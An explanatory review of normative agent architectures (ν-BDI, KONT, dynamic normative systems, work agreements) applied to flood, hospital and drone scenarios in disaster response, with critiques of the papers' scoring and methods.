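*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, describes a hypothetical human team responding to a flood with the help of software assistants. The assistants pass messages between team members, monitor the weather and the water level, and help people choose a plan. The architecture is ν-BDI (with the Greek letter nu), which is different from the n-BDI of the simulated fireman.

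The example has five numbered areas. Area 1 contains high-risk buildings, such as a hospital, and the flooding there has reached a medium level. The plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate everyone to another area, and send in emergency services from a third. There are two norms:

- Do not evacuate people into an unsafe area.
- Once a high-risk area is empty, send emergency services to it from nearby, which for area 1 means from area 2, 3 or 4.

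The plan also requires the services to come from a higher-numbered area than the one receiving the evacuees, which leaves six versions.

In the model, isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. When the assistant starts comparing plans, area 2 is still safe and no ban applies to it, so a check against the current norms alone would approve it as a destination. ν-BDI instead simulates each version one step at a time and updates the norms after every step. It then adds a point for each norm fulfilled and subtracts one for each norm violated:

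| Evacuate to | Send services from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to send from nearby | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

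The fourth version wins, but it would leave area 1 unsecured. The example's only emergency worker, Lee, is in area 3. By the paper's definition of an action, sending services from area 4 affects only workers in area 4, so nobody comes. The duty still counts as fulfilled because the agent performed the named action. Only the first version sends Lee, but it moves the evacuees into danger. The numbering requirement excludes the obvious solution, which is to evacuate people to area 4 and send Lee from area 3.

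ν-BDI can also express duties about results. With a duty to get area 1 secured, instead of a duty to perform the sending action, the simulation would have exposed the failure.

The scoring has another weakness. The full formula is:

utility = value of the plan's goals + (norms fulfilled × reward) − (norms violated × penalty)

Because the agent earns a reward for respecting a ban, a plan in which it creates bans and then respects them can score higher than one in which it creates none. An assistant could gain a point by needlessly isolating an extra area, as long as the resulting ban ended unbroken. Setting the reward to zero removes this incentive. Meneguzzi and colleagues mention a zero reward for a different purpose, as part of a way to make the agent comply with every norm.

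### Restricting one step instead of the whole plan

An earlier system by two of the same researchers, Normative AgentSpeak(L), handled prohibitions by suppressing the plans that would violate them. Its norms could refer only to one very specific instance of a plan or to every instance. A norm against evacuating into unsafe areas could therefore suppress the team's whole evacuation plan, even for safe destinations.

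Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Nu-BDI*, an earlier paper on the architecture, attach the restriction to the step it concerns. Applied to the flood, the method works like this:

| Step | Restriction from the norms |
|---|---|
| Isolate area 1 | None |
| Evacuate to area Y | Y is not 2 |
| Send services from area Z | Z is 2, 3 or 4 |

The agent collects the restrictions and looks for values of Y and Z that satisfy all of them. If no such values exist, or if breaking a norm is worth the penalty, the agent can choose a plan that violates one.

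The printed method handles bans on a range incorrectly. Under a ban on evacuating to areas 3 to 5, the destination must be below 3 or above 5. The method reverses each half of the range separately but joins the results with "and". No area is both below 3 and above 5, so the team again loses the whole plan. Changing "and" to "or" would fix this. The later version of ν-BDI avoids the problem because it simulates each option instead of reversing the ban.

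There is little evidence that ν-BDI works in practice. Meneguzzi and colleagues report testing it on a hypothetical evacuation and claim that it keeps the computation needed to reason about norms reasonable, but they give no running times and leave a detailed analysis of that computation to future work. The earlier paper calculates only that the work of attaching restrictions grows with the product of the numbers of plans, steps and active norms. Both versions rank plans by their intended effects, and the later one explicitly assumes that every action succeeds. In a flood, an evacuation can stall halfway, leaving people in the unsafe area that the plan was supposed to avoid.

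### When strict rules block treatment

In computer science, safety means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. Nobody can guarantee either when agents are free to disobey, so Kafalı and colleagues relax both definitions to accept a failure if someone is accountable for it.

In one example, a hospital requires doctors to log in before they open patients' records. A public emergency then brings in several unconscious patients who need surgery immediately and can't consent to anything. The hospital has too few doctors of its own, and visiting doctors have no login. If everyone follows a rule that admits only logged-in experts to the operating room, surgeons who could save lives are kept out.

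KONT compares sets of norms in different "modes", each listing what the agents can do. Patients can consent in regular practice but not in the emergency, and doctors can't log in when the server fails. The formal definition doesn't fully separate ability from authorisation. In one example, the patient has an unconditional authorisation to consent, and consent authorises the doctor to open the record. Kafalı and colleagues rightly conclude that the doctor can't get access this way in the emergency, but their definition counts anything with an unconditional authorisation as available, which would include the consent of an unconscious patient.

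They offer five patterns for designing the norms. The first three create norms, and the last two strengthen them:

| Pattern | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | An authorisation | A doctor who has logged in may open records |
| Achievement | A commitment | In an emergency, the doctor operates |
| Guard | A prohibition | The doctor does not disclose health information |
| Progress | A stronger commitment | In an emergency or with consent, the doctor treats and operates |
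| Fortify | A stronger prohibition | The doctor neither discloses the information nor consults a colleague about it |

Progress increases liveness but may reduce safety, and Fortify does the reverse. The drawback in the last example is that a doctor who can't consult a colleague may choose the wrong treatment.

To measure the trade-off, Kafalı and colleagues wrote a program that compares two sets of norms for surgical procedures. The strict set bars outside doctors from operating, while the flexible set allows them to operate when regular practice breaks down. The liveness score is the share of 48 possible procedures that a set supports. The safety score is 1 minus the share of supported procedures that outside doctors would perform.

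| Mode | Norms | Procedures supported | Liveness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | Strict | 9 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Regular practice | Flexible | 9 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Medical emergency | Strict | 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Medical emergency | Flexible | 35 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Server failure | Strict | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Server failure | Flexible | 10 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

When the server fails, the strict hospital treats nobody and gets a perfect safety score of 1.00. The formula is undefined here, because it divides zero by zero, so the 1.00 must be a convention.

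The low scores for the flexible norms are also misleading. In the emergency, a safety score of 0.14 means that the hospital's own doctors would perform 5 of the 35 procedures, the same number as under the strict norms. The other 30 are additional procedures that outsiders would perform. The score falls because of who performs them, not because the program found any botched operations or leaked records.

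This also conflicts with the paper's argument. Kafalı and colleagues argue that the flexible norms increase liveness without reducing safety, because visiting doctors must be experts with a state-wide login. A score that counted only unqualified doctors as unsafe would fit that argument better. All the figures come from a program with generated costs for the procedures, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it in a real hospital.

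Their most useful suggestion for rescue services is a central registry of credentials, which could increase liveness and safety. A fire department could register neighbouring crews and their drones before the flood season instead of checking them when they arrive. Since a flood can cut the connection to the registry, each command post would need its own copy.

### Norms that change as the incident develops

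A ban on entering a district may make sense during the search for survivors and not during the clean-up, even if the streets look the same. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, call a set of norms *static* if it always forbids the same actions in the same physical situation. A *dynamic* normative system also has a normative state, which works as a memory for the rules. The designer specifies four things:

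- the possible normative states
- the one that applies at the start
- which combinations of actions are forbidden in each physical situation and normative state
- how a new physical situation changes the normative state.

Their example has one producer that can serve only one of two customers at a time. At a fire, this would be like a water tanker that can fill one engine at a time, with crews A and B both coming back for more. The physical situation is the same whenever both are waiting, so a static rule has to treat it the same way every time. Such a rule can only forbid serving A, forbid serving B, or allow either. The first two leave one crew without water. The third allows the tanker to choose A every time, so B may never get any.

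A dynamic rule solves this by storing whose turn it is. If it is A's turn, the tanker must serve A, and the turn then passes to B. The next time both crews are waiting, the tanker must serve B, even though the situation is otherwise the same. A queue works too, and it doesn't reserve a turn for a crew that needs no water.

Both rules guarantee that each crew eventually gets water, but not that the crew with people trapped inside gets it first. That would require the normative state to depend on the victims as well, and each addition makes the rules harder to work out. Deciding whether any static system can achieve a given objective is NP-complete, so the computing time usually grows very quickly with the size of the problem. For dynamic systems, the same question is EXPTIME-complete, which is even harder in the worst case, and the system may need an exponential number of normative states.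 A department should therefore work out such rules before the incident, using a small model.

The agents also have to know which normative state applies. Huang and colleagues assume that agents already in the system know its norms, and they separately study whether a newcomer could infer the current norms from what it observes. At a disaster, it is safer to tell the newcomer the current norms, because it might otherwise act on old ones, like the drone that never received the airspace closure notice.

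### Two agencies and one drone

The hardest conflicts arise when the norms come from more than one organisation. In a hypothetical case, a fire department's drone is filming a flooded street at 2:00 pm. A boat crew from another county's rescue service is using the video to steer round submerged cars, and the drone has committed to filming until the crew reaches a balcony. The fire department then orders all its drones out of the street because a helicopter will arrive at 2:04.

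Like the rule checkers described earlier, ν-BDI may miss the conflict, because "leave the street" and "send video" have different names. Even if somebody specified that the drone can't film the boat once it has left, the ν-BDI score wouldn't favour either leaving or staying if all norms had the same weight, because each action would fulfil one norm and violate the other.

Lawyers have standard ways to resolve such conflicts. One is rank, under which the norm from the higher authority prevails. This works if both agencies answer to one incident commander who knows about the boat. Without such a commander, the fire chief has no authority over the boat's crew. The drone would obey its own chief, who may not know that a crew from another county depends on it.

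Recency gives priority to the latest norm. The order came after the commitment, so the drone should leave. But if the crew repeats its request a minute later, the drone should come back, and the two agencies could keep reversing each other's instructions. An order that a damaged radio network delivers ten minutes late may also look like the newest one unless it carries its time of issue. Comparing those times reliably requires the agencies' clocks to agree.

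Under the principle of specificity, an exception overrides a general rule. The principle gives a clear answer only when one norm's conditions include the other's, as with a rule for all buildings and an exception for buildings with a trapped child. It gives no clear answer here, because neither the order nor the commitment is a special case of the other. The order applies to drones in that street whether or not they are helping a crew, and the commitment applies while the crew is in the water whether or not a helicopter is coming. Treating the commitment as the exception because it concerns one drone and one crew, while the order covers every drone in the department, might leave the drone in the helicopter's path.

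Negotiation can produce a better result than any of these, because it isn't limited to choosing one norm. For example, the helicopter could wait, or the drone could film from the far end of the street. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* treats such requests to relax an obligation as a complication. They also take time during a flood. If the drone needs one minute to clear the street, it must start leaving by 2:03. If the crew needs two minutes to reach the balcony, it must know by 2:01 that the video will stop. The agencies therefore have one minute to reach an agreement, and finding each other's radio channel could take that long.

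It would be better to settle the terms when the two agencies first share the drone. *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements* describes a framework for such arrangements in disaster-response teams. An agreement names who owes the task, who is entitled to it, the condition that triggers it, what has to happen, how long the agreement lasts, and whether the parties have accepted it. For the drone, it could look like this:

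| Part of the agreement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The drone |
| Creditor | The boat crew |
| Antecedent | The crew is in the water |
| Consequent | The drone sends video |
| Lifespan | Until the crew reaches the balcony, or two minutes after the drone warns that it must leave |
| Acceptance | Both agencies have agreed |

At 2:00 the drone would warn the crew, film for two more minutes, and leave the street by 2:03. It would then have kept its commitment and obeyed the order, provided the order set a deadline rather than requiring it to leave at once.

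If the helicopter were only a minute away, the drone would not have time to give the boat crew two minutes' notice. The drone should probably leave anyway, because a collision could kill everyone on the helicopter, while the crew may be able to stop the boat and hold on to something. The crew may not be able to do that in a fast current, which is a reason to require two minutes' warning in the helicopter's procedure as well as the drone's.

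### Organisational models and tests with responders

Researchers have also modelled whole response organisations. As Meneguzzi and colleagues summarise it, the general-purpose model MOISE+ describes an organisation's roles and groups, breaks its shared goals down into missions for individual agents, and specifies which missions each role must or may take on. It has no prohibitions, so a designer could use it to assign a crew to search a street but would need another kind of rule to keep the crew out of an unsafe house.

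Other models deal with crises specifically. Quillinan, Brazier and colleagues use simulated agents in *Developing Agent-based Organizational Models for Crisis Management* because live exercises with personnel and extras are expensive and slow. Their companion paper, *Using Agent-based Organisational Models for Crisis Management* (2009), examines how roles and lines of communication change as a crisis escalates. According to the website Being Here, the researchers base these models on the official plans and simulate different disasters to find out whether the plans are good enough.

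*Developing a multi-agent system of a crisis response organization* keeps the model of the organisation separate from the model of the disaster. A researcher can then simulate the same flood under different command structures and attribute any difference in the results to the structure. Such comparisons help find weak points in a plan, such as a single officer through whom every message has to pass. They can't establish that tired people at a real flood would follow the plan as the simulated agents do.

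Some robotics projects have involved responders more directly. *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue* (Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues, 2012) describes a system designed around its users, with ground robots and small drones at the site and several people at a remote command post. Members of fire services in Germany and Italy co-wrote the paper. A later project, TRADR, planned repeated missions over a changing disaster site with one drone and up to two ground robots, followed by a joint exercise.

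The framework for work agreements comes closest to a practical test of explicit norms in a rescue team. Its developers built it into the TRADR system and report that the team adapted as intended. This is encouraging, but the developers were assessing their own system in a research project.

The thesis *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* extends the idea to a first responder, a team leader and a software agent. When worsening weather threatens the responder, the agreements determine whom the agent involves, how it notifies them, and whether a robot takes over the task. The robot provision is a kind of abort rule for teams, because the person withdraws but the work continues. The thesis tested its designs in simulation.

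Real disasters offer few chances to try out team norms. As of 2018, responders had operated robots at disasters by remote control and used only the robots' most reliable functions, because a high-risk mission leaves no room for experiments. Exercises are safer, and they could include the conflict over the drone, with two real agencies, two radio networks and a helicopter that arrives early.
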